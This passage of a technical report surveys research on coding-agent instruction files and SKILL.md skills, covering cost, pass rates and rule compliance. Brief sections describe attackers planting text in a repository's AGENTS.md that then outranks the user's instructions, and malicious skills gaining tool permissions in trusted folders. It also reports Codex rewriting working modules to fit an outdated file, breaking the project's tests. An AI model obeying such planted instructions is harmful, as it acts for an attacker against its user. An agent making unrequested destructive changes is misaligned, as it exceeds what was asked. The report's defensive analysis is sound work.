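The file's message role matters most when the file and the user disagree. Suppose AGENTS.md requires the full test suite before every commit, but the user has only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment and asks the agent to skip the tests. Under the official guidance, the user's request takes precedence. In Codex and Claude Code the two instructions have equal rank, so the instruction hierarchy allows the model to follow the user. In Cline the file arrives as a system message, so a model that applied the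 hierarchy strictly would run the tests anyway.

Models do not strictly follow the priority order of message roles, so the effect of a role is hard to predict. Laddha and colleagues tested models on tool and file choices and found that they obeyed a policy more often when it was a labelled user message. Models may therefore even obey AGENTS.md less when a harness gives it a higher role.

Anyone who can get a change into a repository can edit its AGENTS.md. When the file is sent in the system role, their text takes priority over the user's instructions, and attackers exploit this. Gemini CLI's just-in-time mode comes closer to matching each file's role to its author, because it keeps the user's personal file in the system message and sends the repository's files as user messages.

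Besides AGENTS.md, Codex loads a summary of its own notes from past sessions. This summary enters as a developer message with user scope, so the agent's notes rank above the instructions that the project's developers wrote in AGENTS.md and apply to more projects.

### What it costs to carry the file

Because the harness resends the context at every step, the model processes an instruction file many times during one task. The developer-written files in the benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues averaged 641 words, with a range from 24 to 2,003. At about four tokens for every three words, the average file comes to 855 tokens. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5 took about 45 steps per task when it had these files, so the total is

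$$855 \times 45 \approx 38{,}000 \text{ input tokens.}$$

The average comes from 138 tasks in only 12 Python repositories, so other projects may differ a good deal. The number of steps also varies by agent. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 13.6 steps on the same tasks, which would lower the total to about 12,000 tokens.

Most of these tokens are cheap because the file sits unchanged near the start of the context, where it can be cached. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At the full price, 38,000 tokens would cost about 30 cents. If the model processes the file once at the full price and reads it from the cache for the other 44 steps, the cost is about 1.4 cents, plus any charge for storing it. The larger expense is the extra work the instructions lead the agent to do, such as running more tests.

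## What AGENTS.md files change in an agent's work

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, measured how much extra work instruction files cause and whether that work leads to more correct code. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, called the benchmark AGENTbench and was more negative about instruction files than the current one. Some later papers still cite it for the claim that these files tend to lower pass rates, but the current results are closer to no effect.

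### Pass rates with and without a file

SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from SWE-bench, uses popular Python repositories, none of which has an instruction file written by its developers. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore built CTXBENCH, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories that have such files. Each task comes from a past pull request. The agent gets the code as it was before the change and a description of the bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check its work. A language model wrote the descriptions and the new tests. The researchers reviewed all of them and edited the tests for 25 tasks, because some would have rejected a correct solution over a detail such as the wording of an error message.

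Four agents were tested under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file the agent had generated using its harness's own command for creating one, and with the developers' file. Only the first two conditions were possible on SWE-bench Lite. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
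|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). Files with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Generated files lowered the rate by about 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37) and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The pass rate was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), the only difference that passed the usual 0.05 threshold. The CTXBENCH rates each have a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points.

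The rise in cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. All the increases were statistically significant. Claude Code, for example, cost $1.15 per CTXBENCH task without a file and $1.30 with the developers' file. Keeping the file in the cache accounts for only a cent or two of the difference.

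### What the agents did differently

Gloaguen and colleagues found from tool calls that agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. The agents also used the tools named in the file. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, agents ran it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. The lack of improvement was therefore not due to agents ignoring the file.

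Overviews of the codebase did not help agents find the relevant code meaningfully sooner. Eight of the twelve developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the files generated by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Yet instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with them because it spent steps searching for the instruction file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

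One reason is that the overview usually repeats what the repository already contains. To test this, the researchers deleted all other documentation, including README files and example code, and reran every agent except Claude Code. With that documentation gone, generated files raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file may therefore be useful in a project with almost no documentation.

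Advice on testing was the clearest source of extra cost. Removing the testing section from generated files cut the cost of a CTXBENCH task for Codex with GPT-5.2 from $0.47 to $0.37, while the pass rate barely changed (68.1% to 66.7%, p = 0.80). A team may still want the extra tests for reassurance, but they did not produce more correct solutions here. All the tasks were in Python, which models know well, so a file might help more with an obscure language or build system.

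### Do instruction files make agents faster?

The results of a January 2026 study seem to show the opposite. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, once with and once without the repository's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median input tokens rose slightly.

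Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code worked, so their findings cannot contradict the ETH Zurich pass rates. They looked at 50 results by hand, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

The two studies' results on effort conflict. In the ETH Zurich experiment, Codex with GPT-5.2 took slightly more steps with the developers' files and produced 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out its answer. Part of the difference may come from the tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines, and only AGENTS.md files that described the project, its architecture and its conventions. The changes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines, and the files could contain anything. Although a run can also finish sooner but cost more if the model writes less and reads more, that doesn't explain why reasoning went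 up in one study while total output went down in the other.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured correctness and effort in 288 runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with three runs of each task under each of three conditions. The agent received no file, the full AGENTS.md, or a hint pointing to wiki pages that it could open when needed.

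| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Khatri estimates that the true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but the experiment was small. Khatri's simulation suggests it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The result is weak evidence on its own, though it agrees with the larger ETH Zurich study. Codex was also no faster with a file, so the experiment, which used a newer model and different tasks, did not reproduce the speed-up that Lulla and colleagues measured.

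Khatri also looked at the attempts that failed only a few tests and found that missing information was seldom the problem. In one task, the program should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried the request after it had failed. A typical AGENTS.md would not prevent this kind of mistake.

Claude Code did save time on one project. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the AGENTS.md and 1.67 times with the wiki page. Average running time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 with the AGENTS.md and 2,032 with the wiki page. The result comes from five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment, so it needs repeating. But it is plausible, because without a warning an agent can learn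 that a test suite is slow only by waiting for it.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because only borderline tasks can show an effect, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or impossible for another. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for exactly one of them. This is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent, but it does little to explain the disagreement. Khatri describes the ETH Zurich work as a study of Claude agents, although three of its four agents ran on other companies' models, and Lulla and colleagues did not measure correctness.

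### Random rules and prohibitions

The studies so far compare having a file with not having one, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied the rules inside the file in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026). They collected 679 instruction files from GitHub and tested different sets of rules with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without any rules, so that a rule could either help or hurt.

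The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules. It solved 63.8% with a carefully chosen set of good practices, and the same share with three random files from GitHub. It solved 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of project, and 56.9% with a set of popular rules whose sentences were in scrambled order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of instructions matters more than their content, perhaps because any instructions prompt the model to work more carefully.

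An unlucky run without rules could explain much of these improvements. Zhang and colleagues compared all seven sets of rules with the same single run without rules, so the seven improvements are not independent evidence. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules and between 59% and 67% with 1 to 50 rules. The two results without rules differ by ten points, which is most of the largest gain they found.

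In a third experiment, the one the paper's title refers to, Zhang and colleagues removed each of 18 rules in turn and measured the pass rate on 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the pass rate by more than 5 points: do not refactor unrelated code, do not add dependencies, and do not change unrelated files. Removing any of four others, all positive instructions, raised it by more than 5 points: read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases, and preserve compatibility. Removing any of the other eleven made little difference.

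With only 35 tasks, a difference of two tasks crosses the 5-point threshold. The pattern is statistically significant at that threshold (p = 0.029) but not at 10 points (p = 0.25), and a test without a threshold gives p ≈ 0.13. Removing the ban on unrelated refactoring had the largest effect, a 20-point drop, but this would not be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

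One reasonable explanation is that a prohibition keeps a change small, while a positive instruction can add work that the task did not require. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a rules file required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, although the tasks did not ask for them. Codex followed the rule and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of three other agents changed by less than 2.5 points.

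Adding more kinds of content doesn't reliably help either. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had agents write AGENTS.md files with every combination of five kinds of content, then rebuild five small Python libraries from those files alone. Including all five kinds did not consistently improve the code. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, benefited most from a description of the main functions, while GPT-5.4 most often passed every test when it had step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the library. Few developers use an AGENTS.md to rebuild a whole library, so the most useful content may be different for ordinary maintenance.

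### How reliably agents follow the rules

An agent may use a command named in the file and still fail to follow a rule that applies to every function it writes. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a simple rule: begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program then checked each function. Across 1,650 sessions, no agent wrote the comment when the rule was absent. With the rule, Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote it in 60% to 68% of functions, however McMillan arranged the file.

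| What McMillan changed | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file: line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files: CLAUDE.md only, with AGENTS.md, or with two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

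None of these differences is statistically significant. For the length of the file and the contradictory rule, a further analysis gave positive evidence of no effect. For the other two, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about 6 points. The experiment therefore doesn't support Anthropic's 200-line recommendation, at least for one short and unambiguous rule.

Compliance varied more with the work itself. The agent wrote the comment in 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page but in only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. It also tended to comply less as a session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If an agent starts at 70%, its odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Ten functions later they are

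$$2.33 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 1.31,$$

which corresponds to a compliance rate of about 57%. This is an average over quite different tasks. In one of the three longer tasks there was no steady decline, and in another the decline was much steeper. McMillan had not planned this analysis in advance. In the sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, it typically did so by the fourth function, so lapses are not confined to very long sessions.

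Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects. They collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) made by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories, along with the instruction file in force at the time of each commit. They had a language model write a checking script for every instruction that leaves visible evidence in the code. This excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", because the resulting files do not show whether the agent obeyed. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

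Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. This split is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other. Copilot's commits complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code's (52.2%) or Codex's (51.2%), although the gap with Codex was not significant when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with few commits.

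These figures are rough. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly checked their instruction. Many of the faulty scripts treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes agents seem less obedient. Others counted a commit as compliant when it contained nothing to check, which makes agents seem more obedient. The study also didn't compare against agents working without a file, so agents may have complied with some instructions by doing what they would have done anyway.

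### When the file is out of date

An agent that follows its instruction file can go wrong when the file is wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. To see how agents handle outdated files, they built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages in a project where every module used `logging`. They asked Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature that involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

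When an outdated AGENTS.md file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file 86.2% of the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

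Xu and Wu attribute this to message role, since the file arrives as a user message and the code as a lower-ranked tool result. The agents' behavior fits that explanation, but Xu and Wu never sent the same outdated rule in a tool result, so the agents may instead have preferred an explicit request to a pattern they had to infer.

The remedy is one sentence in the user's personal instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to list each disagreement in its final reply. With this sentence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules. The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

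The sentence is written for cases where the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects, but sometimes the code is out of date instead. A team halfway through replacing `print` with `logging` wants new code to follow the written rule, but an agent following the sentence would copy the old modules. The same applies to the broken import rules that Ghimire and Damian found. The second half of the sentence is useful either way, because a developer can use the list of disagreements to decide which side to correct.

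### Turning rules into checks

If agents follow about 60% of their instructions, a team can either rewrite the instructions or stop relying on the model to follow them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) takes the second approach, with a system that turns an instruction file into programs that check the agent's work.

1. The system splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
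2. A language model sorts the rules by what a program would have to inspect: the agent's commands, its code, or the structure of the project.
3. Claude Code writes a checking program for each rule.
4. While the agent works, the programs run and report any violation, so that the agent can correct it before finishing.

The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile`. Sharma's system intercepts the command and returns an error containing the rule and the correct procedure. For rules about code, it analyses the syntax of the changed files, and for rules about structure, it checks where new files are and which modules import which. Some rules are too general for these checks, such as VS Code's ban on one component using another's stored settings. For these, a language model judges the change and gives only a warning.

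Sharma tested the system on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Agents complied with 67.0% of the rules when these were only in the prompt and 88.3% with the checks. Sharma reports that the checks caused no loss of functional correctness. Compliance was only 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work against the rules, and its feedback cost 3.4 times as much as that of the checks.

A check can also be wrong and block legitimate work. Errors in the scripts that Voria and colleagues generated show how easily this happens, although their model was much smaller than the one that wrote Sharma's checks. Developers should read a generated check before letting it block anything. These checks are for honest mistakes, and stopping an attacker takes stronger measures.

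### What to put in the file

The most useful lines give an agent information that is slow or impossible to find in the code. Agents reliably use the commands named in a file, so an unusual test command or a warning about a slow test suite is likely to change what they do. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the README does not already cover. For the `shop` project from the earlier example, that advice would sort some typical lines as follows.

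| Possible line in AGENTS.md | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In `billing`, run `make test-billing`. The full suite takes 25 minutes." | Keep it | The agent would otherwise discover this by waiting |
| "Do not refactor code unrelated to the task." | Keep it | It had the largest effect of the 18 rules that Zhang and colleagues tested, and it costs little |
| "The `billing` folder contains the invoice code." | Remove it if the README covers it | Overviews did not help agents find the right files sooner |
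| "Write clean code and handle edge cases." | Remove it | It can add work without making the result more correct |
| "Use `print` for status messages." | Remove it if the existing code is consistent | The agent can see the convention, and the line will mislead it if the code changes |
| "`billing` must never import from `web`." | Turn it into an automatic check | Agents break a written rule too often for it to be the only safeguard |

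A team that is changing a convention should say so in AGENTS.md, for example "New code uses `logging`; older modules still use `print`." Otherwise, the agent has to guess whether the file or the code is out of date.

Gloaguen and colleagues also advise testing a file before adopting it. Few teams could do this by comparing pass rates, since Khatri's simulation suggests they would need well over a hundred tasks to detect even a 10-point difference. Teams can much more easily run a handful of tasks with and without a new line in the file and check whether the agent uses the right command, leaves unrelated files alone and finishes sooner.

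## How a skill is found, loaded and run

Instruction files work best for short facts that matter in most sessions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends moving a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once it has grown into a procedure, so that it doesn't take up context in sessions that don't need it.

### The SKILL.md format

Every skill folder must contain a file named `SKILL.md`. The file begins with settings in YAML, a plain-text format for labelled values, followed by instructions in Markdown. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires two settings. The `name` can have up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it.

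For the `shop` project, the team might write a skill for reviewing changes to its invoice code:

```
billing-review/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/compare_totals.py
└── references/tax-rules.md
```

Its SKILL.md could be as short as this:

```
---
name: billing-review
description: Reviews changes to invoice code. Use when the user
  wants a review of a pull request that touches the billing folder.
---
1. Run scripts/compare_totals.py, which calculates 500 sample
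   invoices with the old code and the new code.
2. If any total differs, read references/tax-rules.md and check
   whether the new total is correct.
3. List every difference in the review, with its invoice number.
```

Four other settings are optional: a licence, a note on what the skill needs to run, free-form metadata, and `allowed-tools`, an experimental list of tools the agent may use without asking. The instructions can take any form, but Agent Skills recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and moving details into separate files.

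Willison liked how short the specification is but called it "quite heavily under-specified", and harness developers have filled the gaps in different ways. Claude Code adds more than a dozen settings. According to Anthropic, a skill that uses any of them works in Claude Code but can't be uploaded to the claude.ai website.

### From Anthropic feature to shared standard

Skills were in use before Anthropic announced them. On 10 October 2025, Willison had Claude copy a folder on the machine where it runs code, and found in it instructions and dozens of Python scripts for handling PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Anthropic introduced the feature six days later in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released the format as an open standard on 18 December.

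By 13 December, Codex and ChatGPT supported skills, although OpenAI had not announced it. OpenAI added skills to its API in February 2026. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already oversaw MCP.

The format spread quickly partly because any agent that can read files can use a skill. Barbaste and colleagues found support for SKILL.md in nine of the eleven harnesses they studied, and for MCP in eight. In April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

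### Who decides what enters the context

Loading a skill in stages is called *progressive disclosure*.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The harness searches certain folders for SKILL.md files | The harness |
| Listing | The harness puts each skill's name and description into the context | The harness, within a size limit |
| Loading | The full instructions enter the context | The model, or a user who types the skill's name |
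| Use | The agent reads bundled files or runs scripts | The model requests it, and the harness allows or refuses it |

Codex looks for project skills in `.agents/skills`, in every folder from the starting folder up to the repository root. Claude Code does the same with `.claude/skills`, and also picks up skills from a subfolder once the model reads or edits a file there. Both follow symbolic links, so a team that uses both programs can keep one copy of each skill and link to it.

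Harnesses differ in how they handle a personal skill and a project skill with the same name. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* describes a universal convention that the project's version takes precedence. Claude Code uses the personal version instead, and Codex can show both. A developer with an old personal copy of `billing-review` would therefore never get the team's version in Claude Code.

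**Listing.** The specification puts the name and description at about 100 tokens per skill and recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000. For 50 skills, the listing takes

$$50 \times 100 = 5{,}000 \text{ tokens,}$$

whereas loading all the instructions at that recommended maximum would take

$$50 \times 5{,}000 = 250{,}000 \text{ tokens,}$$

more than a 200,000-token context window can hold. The larger figure is a ceiling for skills that keep to the recommendation, and shorter skills would take less. The smaller one is typical rather than a maximum, since a description of the full 1,024 characters comes to about 250 tokens.

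Even a 5,000-token skill listing can exceed the harness's limit. Claude Code limits the listing to 1% of the context window, or roughly 2,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, and Codex limits it to about 2%. When the listing is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. A newly installed skill may therefore be among the first to lose the description that would have led the model to it. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains that Codex shortens descriptions first, then leaves some skills out and shows a warning. With a one-million-token window, all 50 descriptions would fit in either harness.

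**Loading.** Most harnesses let the model choose which skill to load and do no keyword matching. The model compares the request with the skill descriptions, then either opens SKILL.md with its file-reading tool or calls a special tool with the skill's name. When the model reads the file itself, the instructions arrive as a tool result, the least trusted role in the instruction hierarchy. The model still has a reason to follow them, because the harness's instructions direct it to load a matching skill before starting work.

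A user can load a skill directly, rather than leaving the choice to the model, by typing `/billing-review` in Claude Code or `$billing-review` in Codex. Skill authors can also make this the only way to load a skill, which Anthropic recommends for actions such as deploying a program. In that case, Claude Code leaves the skill's description out of the context.

In Claude Code, an author can also place shell commands inside the instructions. The harness runs these commands and replaces each one with its output before the model sees the text, so a review skill could already include the latest changes when the model reads it. The model does not control whether the commands run, but an administrator can turn the feature off.

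The loaded text stays in the conversation, where compaction can remove it. After compaction, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, starting with the most recent, up to a total of 25,000 tokens, which is enough for five skills of the maximum recommended length. Agent Skills advises harness developers to protect skill text from compaction entirely, because an agent that loses its instructions keeps working without them and shows no error.

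### What a script may do

In the example, the model runs `compare_totals.py` through the shell tool, and only the script's output enters the context. Anthropic's PDF skill similarly uses a Python script to list all the fields in a form, so the model doesn't need to read the script or the PDF. A script also does the same thing every time, while a model following written steps may not.

The specification defines no separate permissions or sandbox for scripts. In Claude Code, a script runs as an ordinary shell command, so it can read, change and send whatever the agent's other commands can. The harness may ask the user for approval first, but the user sees a command such as `python3 scripts/compare_totals.py`, not the script's code.

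The `allowed-tools` setting lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user for permission. Despite its name, it doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. In Claude Code, the permission lasts until the user's next message, even though the skill's text stays in the context. Skill authors can make the permission narrow or broad. One of Anthropic's sample skills approves a single bundled script, while another approves every `python3` command, which would include any Python program the model wrote during that turn. For skills that come with a repository, the setting takes effect only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Attackers have reason to trick users into trusting a folder, since a malicious skill in it could then use the tools it lists without asking.

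### How often models load and follow skills

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, measured whether agents can use skills without help. They selected 79 real skills, mostly from a pool of more than 105,000 on GitHub, and wrote 177 tasks that fall within a skill's scope but don't reveal its procedure. They scored only requirements that a strong model failed to meet without reading the skill. Eight models attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, and each run received three scores:

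- *Trigger* ($g$) is 1 if the agent opened the right skill and 0 if it did not.
- *Compliance* ($C$) is the weighted share of required steps that the agent carried out.
- *Boundary* ($B$) is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respected.

The overall score is

$$SU = g\,(0.7\,C + 0.3\,B).$$

An agent scores zero if it never opens the skill, however good its work is. If it opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps and respects 70% of the prohibitions, it scores 0.63.

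The first figure in each table cell is for Claude Code and the second is for Codex. The compliance and boundary figures cover only the runs in which the agent opened the skill.

| Model | Trigger, % | Compliance, % | Boundary, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6 / 83.6 | 60.6 / 62.6 | 70.9 / 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0 / 88.1 | 63.8 / 62.6 | 71.0 / 72.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2 / 96.6 | 62.5 / 49.0 | 72.3 / 70.9 |
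| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3 / 86.4 | 59.2 / 49.7 | 69.8 / 65.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6 / 68.4 | 59.0 / 30.4 | 65.0 / 57.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7 / 70.6 | 57.6 / 52.9 | 46.4 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4 / 65.0 | 58.8 / 57.1 | 69.9 / 70.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4 / 70.6 | 63.8 / 59.9 | 63.2 / 61.6 |

GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best overall score, 0.613. It opened the right skill almost every time but carried out less than two thirds of the required steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, also in Claude Code, opened the skill in only a third of runs but then followed it about as well as the strongest models. Agents usually kept to prohibitions better than they completed procedures. Prohibitions are easier to follow because an agent can respect them by doing nothing.

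The four models that seldom opened skills in Claude Code opened them much more often in Codex, possibly because Codex lets the model open SKILL.md like any other file, while Claude Code has a special tool for it. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation. Compliance is harder to compare between Claude Code and Codex, because they allowed 120 steps per run in Claude Code and 80 in Codex. Their overall scores for the weaker models also vary within the paper. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code scores 0.250 in the main results and 0.195 in a later analysis that uses the same formula. The gaps between strong and weak models are much larger than this difference. Newer models such as GPT-6 may do better.

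Compliance of around 60% is close to what Voria and colleagues found for instruction files in real projects, although the two studies measured compliance differently. Loading a rule only when it is relevant does not seem to make an agent much more likely to follow it.

### Skills that never load, or load for the wrong task

An agent is more likely to miss the right skill when more skills are installed. Han and colleagues tested this in Claude Code by installing the right skill alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others. The agent opened the right skill less often when others were installed, and most of the drop came between one skill and ten. Almost all of the drop came from runs in which the agent opened no skill, and it rarely opened a wrong one.

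Putting the full text of the skill into Codex's initial instructions raised overall scores most for the models that had seldom opened skills by themselves. In runs where the agent used the skill either way, scores were nearly the same, so the problem was recognising that the skill applied. Skills with obscure names, such as `tdd` or `moltbook-validator`, gained the most. Skill authors therefore have good reason to choose a clear name and write the description in words a user would type. A user who knows which skill applies can also name it in the request.

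A punctuation mistake can also keep the model from finding a skill. For example, the description "Use this skill when: the user asks about PDFs" is invalid YAML because the colon is unquoted. If Claude Code cannot read the settings, the skill still works when a user types its name, but the model has no description to match to a request.

Agents also open skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not require its procedure, such as a release note about a program for which the agent had a coding skill. The six models they tested agreed on all but nine of these tasks. On those nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are among the best at following skills, each opened the skill seven times. A skill's description can help by stating what the skill is not for, and OpenAI recommends giving descriptions clear boundaries.

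Following a skill halfway may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill against runs of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents with an overall score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without skills. Han and colleagues suggest that these agents commit to the skill's tools or file format and then fail to finish the procedure. However, a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason would also have a low score and a poor result, so the comparison cannot establish that following the skill halfway caused the poor result.

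### Skills that assume missing tools

A harness can support SKILL.md and still be unable to carry out a skill's instructions. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a plugin that finds and loads skills but deliberately omits tools for reading their files or running their scripts. In Microsoft's agent framework, developers have to supply a program that runs the scripts. If `billing-review` were loaded without such a program, the model could read the instruction to compare 500 invoices but would have no way to carry it out.

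The optional `compatibility` setting can describe such needs, for example "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv", but Claude Code does not act on it. Codex lets an author declare dependencies more precisely, by naming the MCP servers a skill needs in a separate file. A skill can also fail because of a fault between the harness and the model. Han and colleagues had to exclude Google's Gemini models from their study because the service connecting them to the harness altered the definition of the skill tool, so the models could not call it.

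### One task, three mechanisms

Suppose a user asks an agent to review a pull request that changes how `billing` rounds its totals. An MCP tool, a skill and AGENTS.md would each contribute something different.

| | MCP tool | Skill | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the review | Fetches the pull request from GitHub and posts comments | Sets out the steps and supplies `compare_totals.py` | "In `billing`, run `make test-billing`" |
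| When its text enters the context | At launch, or after a tool search | Description at launch, instructions on loading | In full at launch |
| Who brings it into use | The model, with each call | The model or the user | The harness, in every session |
| Where its code runs | In the MCP server | In the agent's shell | It has no code |

A skill could also reach GitHub without MCP by having the agent run a command-line program. Willison quotes a comment by Sean Lynch that MCP's most valuable advantage over skills is that it keeps the login process outside the agent's context window, and perhaps outside the harness.

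*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface through which other programs can call it. An MCP tool has the interface, with a type for every argument, but no multi-step procedure. A SKILL.md file gives the condition for use in its description and the procedure in its instructions. It has no setting for a finishing condition or typed arguments, so the instructions in `billing-review` have to state what a complete review includes.

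Developers can also combine skills with MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a shared plugin format that puts skills and the settings for MCP servers in one package, so a skill can come with the tools it needs. In another design, an MCP server supplies the skill itself. When a user asks the open-source agent Goose to review a pull request, the model sees a `pr-review` entry and requests its SKILL.md from the server. This works only in harnesses that can read files from an MCP server, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that many cannot yet.

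## Whether skills make agents more reliable

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' performance on the same tasks with and without a set of hand-picked skills, and the skills helped considerably on average. An agent that opens a skill may solve more tasks even if it carries out only 60% of the steps. The benefit is much smaller when agents have to search for a suitable skill, and even a skill on the right subject can make an agent fail.

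### Pass rates with and without skills

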